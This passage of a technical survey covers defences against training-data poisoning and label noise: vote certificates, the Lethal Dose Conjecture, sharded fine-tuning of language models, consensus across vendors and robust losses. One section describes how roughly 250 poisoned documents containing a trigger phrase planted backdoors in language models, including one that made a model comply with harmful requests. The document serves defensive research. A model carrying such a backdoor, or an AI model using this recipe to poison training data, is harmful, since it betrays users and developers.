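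Suppose ten classifiers all vote for "cat", and changing any one vote to "dog" takes 30 wrong labels. "Dog" needs six votes to win, which takes 180 wrong labels, so the true certificate is 179, while the ordinary certificate is five.

The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like simpler models called kernel methods. On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes withstood was up to 26.5% higher for ten shards with this certificate than for 1,000 shards with the ordinary one. In one experiment in the workshop version, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (2026), a single classifier trained on all the data was more robust than any of the ensembles.

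Splitting the data may therefore make robustness easier to prove without increasing it much, and may even reduce it. The most precise results apply to idealised networks. The evidence is also limited to changed labels, so we cannot conclude from these experiments whether fewer shards would be better against attackers who can also add or alter images.

### Why a vote cannot overcome a corrupted majority

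With 50,000 images split into 250 shards, the best possible vote is 250 to 0. Changing 125 votes produces a tie, so the certificate covers at most 125 added or removed images, or 0.25% of the data. For altered images, the limit is 62, or about 0.12%. Both limits are far below the 40,000 outliers in a dataset of this size with α = 0.2.

More shards cannot close this gap, because even with one example per shard, the certificate could not exceed half the number of examples. Levine and Feizi came close to this limit on the easy task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, where an attacker may change only labels. They first divided the 13,007 unlabelled images into two clusters, then let each label cast one vote on which cluster was which digit. This classifier was right on 95.5% of test images and could withstand 5,952 wrong labels, or 45.8% of the total. It fell 4.2 percentage points short of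 half because about 550 images were in the wrong cluster, so their correct labels counted as votes for the wrong answer.

A certificate can also be large when the prediction is wrong. Suppose an attacker supplied 40,000 of the 50,000 images and labelled every cat as a dog. Every shard would be about 80% bad, so nearly every classifier would learn to call a cat a dog. The vote could be unanimous, with a certificate of about 125. That certificate would be valid, but it guarantees only that changing about 125 images would not alter the prediction, and restoring the clean dataset would take 40,000 changes.

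### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence, including a vote, can withstand. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, then no defence can withstand more than order N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. They assume the attacker knows the true distribution and can both add and remove examples. For a task that needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit in a dataset of 50,000 would be around 50, up to a constant factor.

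Intuitively, if N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one of them on average, so it becomes hard to gather enough clean evidence. Learning from a mostly corrupted dataset would be possible only for tasks that need very few examples. List-decodable methods do not contradict this, because they do not have to output a single prediction.

If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is as good as possible up to a constant factor. Splitting N training examples into shards of n gives N/n shards, and if the right class leads by 40% of the votes, the certificate is 0.2N/n. For N = 50,000 and n = 1,000 that is ten, close to the median of nine that Levine and Feizi measured on CIFAR-10. Under the conjecture, substantially stronger defences would require classifiers that learn from fewer examples.

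Wang and colleagues tested this by training the classifiers on more varied distortions of their images, a standard way to make better use of a small dataset. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers reached the same accuracy with half the data, which allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the certificates. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the certificates more than tripled.

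The conjecture has been proved only for simplified tasks. In the first, called bijection uncovering, there are k kinds of input and k labels, and the learner only has to match each kind to its label. It needs on the order of k clean examples to see a given kind, and an attacker can defeat any defence by changing on the order of N/k examples, which is enough to swap the labels of two kinds. In the second, called instance memorization, there are m possible inputs with unrelated labels. Only earlier copies of the same input help the learner, and the attacker has about N/m of them to corrupt.

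Wang and colleagues also count a third case, in which each of k classes is a Gaussian cloud and the right class is the one whose centre is nearest to the test point. The difficulty depends on a number Δ, which shrinks as the test point's distances to the two nearest centres become equal. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least order k/Δ clean examples, and that poisoning a share of order Δ/k of the data defeats any defence. But these results confirm the conjecture only if order k/Δ examples are also enough, and when Δ is small the learner needs more.

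Suppose the test point is 0 and two one-dimensional classes with standard deviation 1 have their centres at 10 and −10.01. Then k/Δ is about 500, but identifying the nearer centre with 75% confidence takes about 18,000 examples, so N/n is about 55 for a dataset of a million. Yet a learner that compares the medians of the two classes would be right more than 99% of the time even after an attacker had added 1,000 points. A constant factor could account for this discrepancy, but the discrepancy grows without limit as the centres approach equal distance from the test point. The conjecture therefore seems to need a qualification for tasks in which each example provides little evidence. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) describes only the first two cases as rigorously proven.

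The same paper points out that the conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen input. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on all inputs may need different poisoned examples for different inputs, and one poisoned dataset may not work for all of them. The lethal dose for a single prediction can therefore be much smaller than the dose needed to ruin the whole classifier.

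## Splitting the training data of language models

Language models learn from text from the public internet. Almost anyone can publish text that ends up in the training data, according to UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. An attacker probably couldn't write most of the training data, but may need only a few hundred documents to poison a model.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

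Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or fragments of words). The poison was meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

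Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and again the number of bad examples mattered more than their share.

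Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data and design a backdoor that survives later training. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

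### What 250 documents could do to a split dataset

Random splitting reduces the number of bad documents in each shard but not their share, and the number seems to be what matters here. Suppose we divide the largest model's 260 billion tokens at random into 20 shards of 13 billion, each enough to train a model of about 650 million parameters. Each shard would receive about 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed on every model. To put 250 documents into each of 11 of the 20 shards, the attacker would need 2,750 if he could choose their shards and about 5,000 if he could not. Fewer than 250 per shard might be enough, since the threshold lies between 100 and 250. Souly and colleagues did not test split datasets.

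A vote certificate is much more conservative, since every shard with a bad document counts as lost. If the 250 documents all land in different shards, even a unanimous vote is certain to survive only with at least 501 shards. If the documents were placed at random, they would land in about 197 of the 501. Each shard would hold about 520 million tokens, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

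The count also depends on whether the hash function assigns whole web pages or pieces of them. A page assigned whole affects one shard. If the developer first cuts long pages into pieces, one page can affect many shards, and Anthropic notes that an attacker with one guaranteed page could make it longer to affect more shards.

### Why a vote on classes does not carry over to text

If a vote treated every possible response as a class, there would be about 10⁴⁷⁰ classes for responses of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Two models that gave the same advice in different words would also vote for different classes.

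Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that voting on one token at a time avoids this problem but creates another. The models choose each token based on the earlier ones, so a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the first token, the models continue from a different text and the certificate no longer applies.

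Many changes to a text are also harmless. Cleaning instructions can begin with "You should" or "To clean", but they must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two guarantees for an attacker who can change up to k training examples:

- **Stability:** he cannot change the token at all. A passage is stable if this holds for every token in it.
- **Validity:** he cannot make the vote produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

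The certificate for a passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens. An attacker with a budget below that number cannot change the first token. The vote on the second token then starts from the same text, so the attacker cannot change that token either, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

For a harmful phrase, they add its opening tokens to the prompt and calculate how many examples it takes to force the next token. They again use the smallest number over all positions. This is safe but overly cautious, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win the vote at every position, including the hardest.

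### Counting the votes an attacker has to move

The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm finds the smallest number of bad examples that could make a chosen token win the vote. As in the basic vote certificate, each bad example can change one model's vote.

1. Move votes from the leading token to the target until the leader is level with the runner-up.
2. Move votes from both of them, keeping them level, until they reach the third token, and continue in the same way.
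3. Stop as soon as the target has more votes than any other token. The number of votes moved is the number of bad examples needed.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" gets nine votes, "I" six, "Unfortunately" three and "Sure" two. Two bad examples can change the winner by moving two votes from "Sorry" to "I". Making "Sure" win takes five bad examples, which move four votes from "Sorry" and one from "I". "Sure" then has seven votes, and "Sorry" and "I" have five each. Four bad examples would be enough if "Sure" won ties.

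The formula in the paper gives six for this example. It appears to include the two votes that "Sure" had at the start, so it overstates the protection when the target already has votes.

Voting after every token is slow because all the models have to wait for each result. Alternatively, each model can write several tokens on its own, and the vote then treats the whole phrase as one class. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes a fifth of the computation. Longer phrases weaken the guarantee, since models that word the same answer differently split the vote.

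### Results for tool calls and safety training

In the largest experiment, the models had to choose the right software tool for a user's request. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on each shard. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

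For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 bad examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call. The maximum for 500 shards is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous in at least half of the cases. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. The comparison does not include a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it does not show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

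The second experiment used human preferences between pairs of responses to make models more helpful and less harmful. Ghitu and Wicker divided the preferences into 20 shards and trained three kinds of model. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token of the response was certified against nine changed examples.

| Model | Token cannot change | Harmful token cannot win, each prompt separately | Harmful token cannot win, all prompts together |
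|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The last column assumes that the attacker must use the same nine changes for all 100 prompts in a batch. The paper's claim of more than 90% certified validity comes from this column, but the column does not show which prompts are safe.

These figures are also hard to reconcile with the separate certificates. With seven changes, only 65.6% of the prompts for Gemma2-2B are certified separately, so on the other 34.4% an attacker can force the harmful token by controlling some set of seven shards. The certificates assume that one bad example controls a shard's vote on every prompt. Under that assumption, an attacker who picked nine of the 20 shards at random would have nine votes for the harmful token against at most 11 for anything else, and would succeed on average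 on more than half of the uncertified prompts. The best choice of nine shards does at least as well, which leaves at most about 80% of all prompts safe, rather than 95.5%.

The stability guarantee covers only short passages. With one changed example, it covers about the first six tokens on average, or about eight with the run-off described in the previous section. With nine changed examples and no run-off, it covers less than one token on average.

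The vote did better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preferences so that the question "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack raised the frequency of such mentions by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and by 5.7 points in the vote. No certificate covers an attack this large, which reaches every shard. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since each shard's model trained for 250 steps and the single model trained for 5,000.

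### What sharded fine-tuning costs and leaves exposed

Splitting need not increase the total amount of training. Twenty runs of 250 steps are as much work as one run of 5,000, although the developer has to manage and store 20 models. Running the models after training is a larger burden. On one graphics processor, a tool call took 150 seconds with 500 models and 0.3 seconds with one. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but needs far more hardware.

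Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers. This made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median number of bad examples needed fell from 249 to 163.

Training each model on less data can also produce strong certificates for responses that may not help the user. In the safety experiment, later phrases were often more stable than earlier ones because many models had fallen back on the same standard refusal, which made the vote hard to change. Ghitu and Wicker attribute this partly to the small amount of data in each shard.

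The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could carry over to every copy and make them all vote for the attacker's output. Fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor, but the certificates do not guarantee this. Protecting the pretraining data in the same way would require separate pretraining runs, and the models would have to be smaller, as calculated above.

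### Adapting a pretrained model from a few examples

In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) also trust the pretrained model but do not split the data. Their method, LeFCert, classifies images with CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. The user supplies ten labelled images for each of five classes, and an attacker may replace some of these 50 images.

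LeFCert measures the distance from a new image to each of the ten examples in a class. With the setting that worked best, it discards the four largest and four smallest distances and adds the other two. It then adds a term for the image's distance to the class's name, weighted by the typical distance between the examples and that name, again after discarding extremes. It predicts the class with the lowest total.

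To certify a prediction against T bad examples, LeFCert calculates the highest and lowest total each class could have after the attack. The prediction is safe if the predicted class's highest total is below every other class's lowest, however the attacker divides the T examples among the classes.

On CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, LeFCert classified 98% of test images correctly and certified 96% against three bad examples. Partition aggregation classified 88% correctly and certified 60%. These figures come from only 50 test images. In a separate test with more images, LeFCert certified 90% against four bad examples and none against five. The attacker can put all five in one class, where they make up half of the ten examples, even though they are only 10% of the data.

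A variant tolerates more bad examples if the attacker can alter each image only slightly. On a set of larger photographs, it certified 28% of test images against nine altered examples, which could be nine of the ten in one class. The altered examples stay close to genuine ones, so the guarantee does not cover arbitrary outliers. The calculation took about an hour for 50 test images, compared with 5.5 seconds for the basic method.

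### Keeping only what several teachers agree on

A company that buys fine-tuning data from several vendors faces a different threat, because a dishonest vendor can corrupt every example it supplies. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a method that requires the company to know which vendor supplied each example, but not which vendors are honest.

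1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model, called a teacher, on each vendor's data.
2. Write a new response to every training prompt, choosing each token with a rule that combines the teachers' probabilities.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model, called the student, on the new responses.

The simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A second rule compares each teacher with the pretrained model. If all the teachers raise a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest increase, and if all lower it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise it keeps the pretrained model's probability. Suppose the pretrained model gives a token a probability of 10%, three bad teachers raise it to 60%, and a good fourth teacher leaves it at 10%. The result before rescaling is then 10%.

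In one test, all four teachers learned to identify what a user wants from a short request. Some also learned from harmful medical advice, and the others from sound medical advice. The table shows how many of 80 responses to medical questions were harmful.

| Method | 1 of 4 teachers bad | 2 of 4 bad | 3 of 4 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Average of the teachers' weight changes | 5 | 19 | 29 |
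| Lowest probability | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Smallest shared change | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student trained on the smallest shared change | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students identified the user's intent 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the pretrained model. A student takes no more compute to run than a single model, while the vote requires running 500 models.

The approach also works when the bad data look harmless. Narang and colleagues gave two teachers a hidden preference for pandas or eagles by training them on number sequences from another model with that preference. Both teachers also learned to end each response with a joke. The student ended 86% of its responses with a joke, but its preference for the two animals exceeded the pretrained model's by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

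In a harder test, five of six teachers learned from harmful medical advice. The smallest-shared-change rule produced five harmful answers out of 320, while a model trained on all the data produced 28. The student produced 12 harmful answers. All six teachers had learned a joke, which appeared in 203 of the student's responses and 251 of those produced by the rule.

These are good results with 75% and 83% of the sources bad, but the bad sources taught the useful skill as well as the honest ones did. The method assumes that more sources support the useful skill than support any one harmful behaviour. When one of four sources did not teach the joke, the lowest-probability rule produced it in none of 128 responses. A rule that needs the support of only three teachers restored it in 104, but in the medical test three bad teachers were enough to satisfy that rule, and it gave 36 harmful answers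 out of 80.

The tests were also small and fairly easy. The bad teachers in the table all learned from the same dataset, and the 80 responses came from 16 questions. Narang and colleagues did not test vendors who adapt their data to the rule. One attacker could also pose as several vendors, and the method has no certificate.

So none of these methods tolerates an arbitrary corrupted majority. If three of four vendors taught nothing useful, the smallest-shared-change rule could still block a harmful behaviour that the honest vendor's data did not support, but only by falling back on the pretrained model. The student would then learn almost nothing from the honest vendor either.

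## Training one neural network on mostly wrong labels

A single neural network can learn from data that are mostly wrong, without a list or a vote, as long as the wrong labels do not agree with each other. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) showed this by keeping all the correctly labelled images in a dataset and adding more images with random labels. A network still recognised 91% of MNIST digits with 100 random labels for every correct one, and reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses for 70% of images.

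### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose there are ten classes and random labels replace 80% of the original ones. One random label in ten is right by chance, so among the images of any class, the true class has 20% + 8% = 28% of the labels and each other class has 8%. The network is not told which labels are right, but "cat" is still the most common label for cats, so predicting "cat" for them fits the data best. Even with 100 random labels per correct one, the true class is still the most common label, with 10.9% of the labels compared to 9.9% for each other class.

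Such a small lead is enough because training averages over many examples. Rolnick and colleagues updated their networks on batches of 128 images, which at this noise level contain only one or two of the original correct labels on average. The random labels push the network's weights in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct ones push in the same direction. Larger batches gave better results, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, adding random labels no longer reduced accuracy.

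Rolnick and colleagues found that a network needs more correct labels when more random labels are mixed in. To recognise 90% of digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A rough calculation predicts slightly slower growth. With r random labels per correct one, the true class leads each other class by a share 1/(1 + r) of all labels. Chance fluctuations in the shares shrink as 1/√n for n labels, so n has to grow as (1 + r)², and the number of correct labels, n/(1 + r), has to grow in proportion to 1 + r.

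### When the wrong labels agree

Now suppose that 80% of the labels are again wrong, but every wrongly labelled cat is labelled "dog". The network that fits the data best then classifies cats as dogs. As with a false line in RANSAC, this would happen even if only slightly more than 20% of the cats were labelled "dog", because only 20% are labelled correctly. More data of the same kind only increases the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

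Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on digits with 20 wrong or random labels per correct one, and gradually concentrated the errors on particular false classes. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common false label was almost as common as the true one. They explicitly assume that errors come from a random process and not from an adversary.

### Robust losses

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label in the dataset. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few labels with very low p can dominate training. A robust loss limits their influence.

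The simplest example is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. If a label is drawn at random from K classes, the average of this loss is 1 − 1/K whatever the network predicts, because its probabilities add up to 1. Random labels therefore do not change which network has the lowest loss. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier proved that this loss tolerates any noise rate below 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten classes, when the errors are spread evenly over the false classes. At exactly 90%, all ten labels are equally likely whatever the true class, so the labels contain no information about it.

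In *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) give one definition that covers many such losses. They apply a function σ to each example's ordinary loss r. The slope of σ is 1 near zero and falls towards 0 as r grows, so σ barely changes small losses and shrinks large ones. One choice is σ(r) = r/(1 + r/c), whose slope is 1/(1 + r/c)². With c = 1, the slope is 0.82 for a label to which the network gives a probability of 90% (r = 0.11), but only 0.03 for a label to which it gives 1% (r = 4.6).

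Minimising the sum of these robust losses is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary losses, with the weights chosen at the same time. This leads to an alternating algorithm:

1. Compute each example's ordinary loss under the current model.
2. Every few rounds, adjust c so that the average slope equals the expected share of inliers.
3. Use the slope at each example's loss as that example's weight.
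4. Take one or more training steps on the weighted losses and return to step 1.

Another choice, σ(r) = min(r, c), makes every weight either 0 or 1. If the expected share of inliers is 20%, the algorithm then trains only on the 20% of examples that the current model fits best.

Talak and colleagues tested the algorithm with 0% to 90% outliers on linear regression, CIFAR-10 and Nerfacto, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. It withstood outliers better than ordinary training on small batches in all three tasks. In the two image tasks, it also did better than two methods that limit the size of the gradients. When noise affected 80% of the pixels, ordinary training did not recover a reasonable picture of the scene, while training with the truncated loss min(r, c) produced a good one.

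However, all these outliers were random. In the regression test their errors averaged zero, so ordinary gradient descent on all the points at once found the right answer without a robust loss. Training failed only when it used one point at a time, because individual outliers kept moving the model away from the right answer.

A truncated loss can fail when the outliers are coordinated. In the earlier RANSAC example, with 200 points on the true line and 300 on a false one, the truncated loss is about 800c for the true line and 700c for the false one, so minimizing it also selects the false line.

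The paper's theory allows arbitrary outliers but makes strong assumptions about everything else. The clean loss must be smooth and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning its gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so training cannot get stuck. No example's clean gradient may point against the average clean gradient, and the weighted outlier gradients must stay below some bound throughout training. According to the theorems, training then gets close to the best model for clean data, and robust weights enlarge the region where this works.

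The assumptions do not seem sufficient. Suppose that 90% of the points are 0, the other 10% are 100, and the loss is half the squared distance. This loss meets the conditions of the paper's theorem for ordinary training, yet ordinary training with small steps ends up near 10 instead of 0. Assuming that the outlier gradients average zero, as the paper does in a separate result, would exclude this case. Talak and colleagues also report difficulty relating convergence to the fraction of outliers, so the theory does not give the fraction at which the method breaks down.

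Other new losses have brought modest gains. ANTIDOTE, from *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025), reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% random noise, compared with 80.4% for the next best loss. At 80% noise, its lead was 1.7 points. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports gains of 3 to 4 points at 60% noise when the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual image.

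### Recent results at 80% and 90% noise

Many recent methods also try to identify wrong labels. Networks learn patterns shared by many images before they memorise individual errors, so wrong labels tend to have higher losses early in training. A common approach keeps the labels with low losses, treats the other images as unlabelled, and trains on the network's own predictions for them.

*HamBR* (2026) adds artificial points in the gaps between classes and trains the network to keep real images away from them. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the methods started from a pretrained network and trained for only 30 passes through the data.

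| Method | 80% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| Best earlier method tested | 77.6% | 49.3% |
| *HamBR* | 80.3% | 62.3% |

Ordinary training does much worse here than in the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, partly because replacing labels removes correct ones. With 90% noise, only about 5,000 of the 50,000 original labels remain, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept all of them. The paper describes the noise as flips to other classes, but at 90% this would make all ten labels equally common among images of each class, and learning would be impossible. The replacements presumably included the true class, which would make 19% of the labels correct.

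In *Holistic Reliability Propagation*, Mao, Peng and Gu (2026) use a small set of clean images to decide how much weight to give each training image's label and the network's own prediction for that image. Their method estimates whether increasing either weight would reduce the loss on the clean images. It sets the two weights separately, so it can ignore both the label and the prediction if neither helps. They report higher average accuracy than strong earlier methods, but claim only that their method remains competitive at the highest noise rates.

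The figures in the table are all for random errors. *HamBR* also tested systematic confusion between similar classes, but only at a rate of 40%, where the true label is still the most common. Above 50%, the false labels would be a pattern shared by many images, so the network would learn them early and a low loss would no longer indicate a correct label.

### Correcting the loss with trusted labels

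A small trusted set can make even coordinated errors useful. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) use it to estimate how often each class receives each label:

1. Train a network on the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted images of each class and average its predicted probabilities. The averages form a table with one row per true class and one column per label.
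3. Train a second network to predict the true classes. For untrusted images, use the table to convert its predictions into expected labels, and compare those with the labels in the dataset. For trusted images, compare the predictions directly.

Suppose that 80% of cats are labelled "dog" and 80% of dogs are labelled "cat". If the second network is certain that an image shows a cat, the table converts this into 20% "cat" and 80% "dog", which matches the labels that cats receive. Training on the mostly wrong labels therefore pushes the network towards the right answer. If the error rate were exactly 50%, cats and dogs would receive the same mixture of labels, and no correction could separate them.

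Hendrycks and colleagues tested noise rates from 0% to 100%. The next table shows the error on CIFAR-10, averaged over these rates, when 5% of the training images had trusted labels.

| Method | Random wrong labels | One false label per class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Training on the trusted images only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Table estimated without trusted labels | 9.1% | 38.6% |
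| Table estimated with trusted labels | 9.0% | 6.6% |

The trusted labels made almost no difference to the correction when the errors were random, but they were essential when the errors were coordinated, because the untrusted labels alone could not show which of two common labels was correct.

The correction also helped with more natural errors, made by a weak classifier whose labels were right only 40% of the time. Even without correction, a network trained on these labels had an error of only 28.3%, because the mistakes were not strongly biased towards particular classes. The correction reduced the error to 19.2% when 10% of the images had trusted labels. More recent work uses smaller trusted sets. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) includes a test on CIFAR-100 with only ten clean images for each of the 100 classes.

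The method of Hendrycks and colleagues assumes that errors depend mainly on the class. If an attacker labels only cats on sofas as dogs, and these are 10% of all cats, the table shows a 10% error rate for every cat. The network can then fit the data better by classifying cats on sofas as dogs. Trusted images of such cats might correct this, but they couldn't if the attacker instead mislabeled images with a secret mark that appears on no trusted image.

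### Filters on a network's features

Filters for estimating a mean look for directions in which the data vary too much. The MIT course notes by Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang describe a defence called spectral signatures, which applies this idea to a network's features (the numbers a late layer computes for each image). If poisoned images differ in meaning from clean ones, their features often lie in a distinct direction, and the defence flags images that lie unusually far along it.

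The guarantee for means assumes that the adversary cannot change how much the inliers vary. This assumption fails for learned features, because the network that computes them was trained on the poisoned data. An attacker may be able to design images that train the network to give clean and poisoned examples similar features. The excess variance would then disappear, and the filter would remove nothing. The attacker could also try to spread out the inliers' features so that the filter removes inliers instead. According to the notes, defending against such attacks is an open problem.

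Computing the features with a fixed network trained on trusted data can restore the condition. The attacker can then choose where the outliers lie but cannot move the inliers. If 200 of 1,000 images labelled "cat" show cats, and the cats' features have limited variance, a list-decodable estimator can return about five possible centres for the class. This guarantee covers only the centres, not a network trained further on the same images.

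### What a list-decodable guarantee would need

These methods have no list-decodable guarantee for deep networks, and neither do the algorithms for means, linear regression and convex losses. Even with unlimited computing time, classification is a problem for short lists, because five possible centres for each of ten classes give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways to choose one centre per class.

A better algorithm might not reduce this number. Suppose a dataset contains ten equally common kinds of image, and each kind carries five different labels equally often, whatever the other details of the image. With α = 0.2, any of the five labels could be the true one for each kind, so the data are consistent with 9.8 million different classifiers. Any two of these disagree on at least 10% of images. By the symmetry argument, a list that is sure to contain a classifier with an error below 5% needs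 an entry for every one of them. But ten trusted labels, one for each kind of image, would identify the right classifier.

Proving that the list can be short would therefore require a condition that links the different kinds of image, so that the correct labels for some inliers determine the labels for the rest. Anti-concentration does this for linear regression by preventing two different rules from agreeing on many inliers. Deep networks can memorise arbitrary labels, so two networks can agree on a fifth of the inliers and disagree on all the others. The proof would have to restrict the networks, the images or both.

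Such a theorem would also have to show that training finds the right candidates even though the loss is not convex. A linear rule is the simplest neural network, so the same statistical query lower bound would apply to any theorem general enough to include linear regression with Gaussian attributes. Under that bound, the resources required rise steeply as α shrinks.
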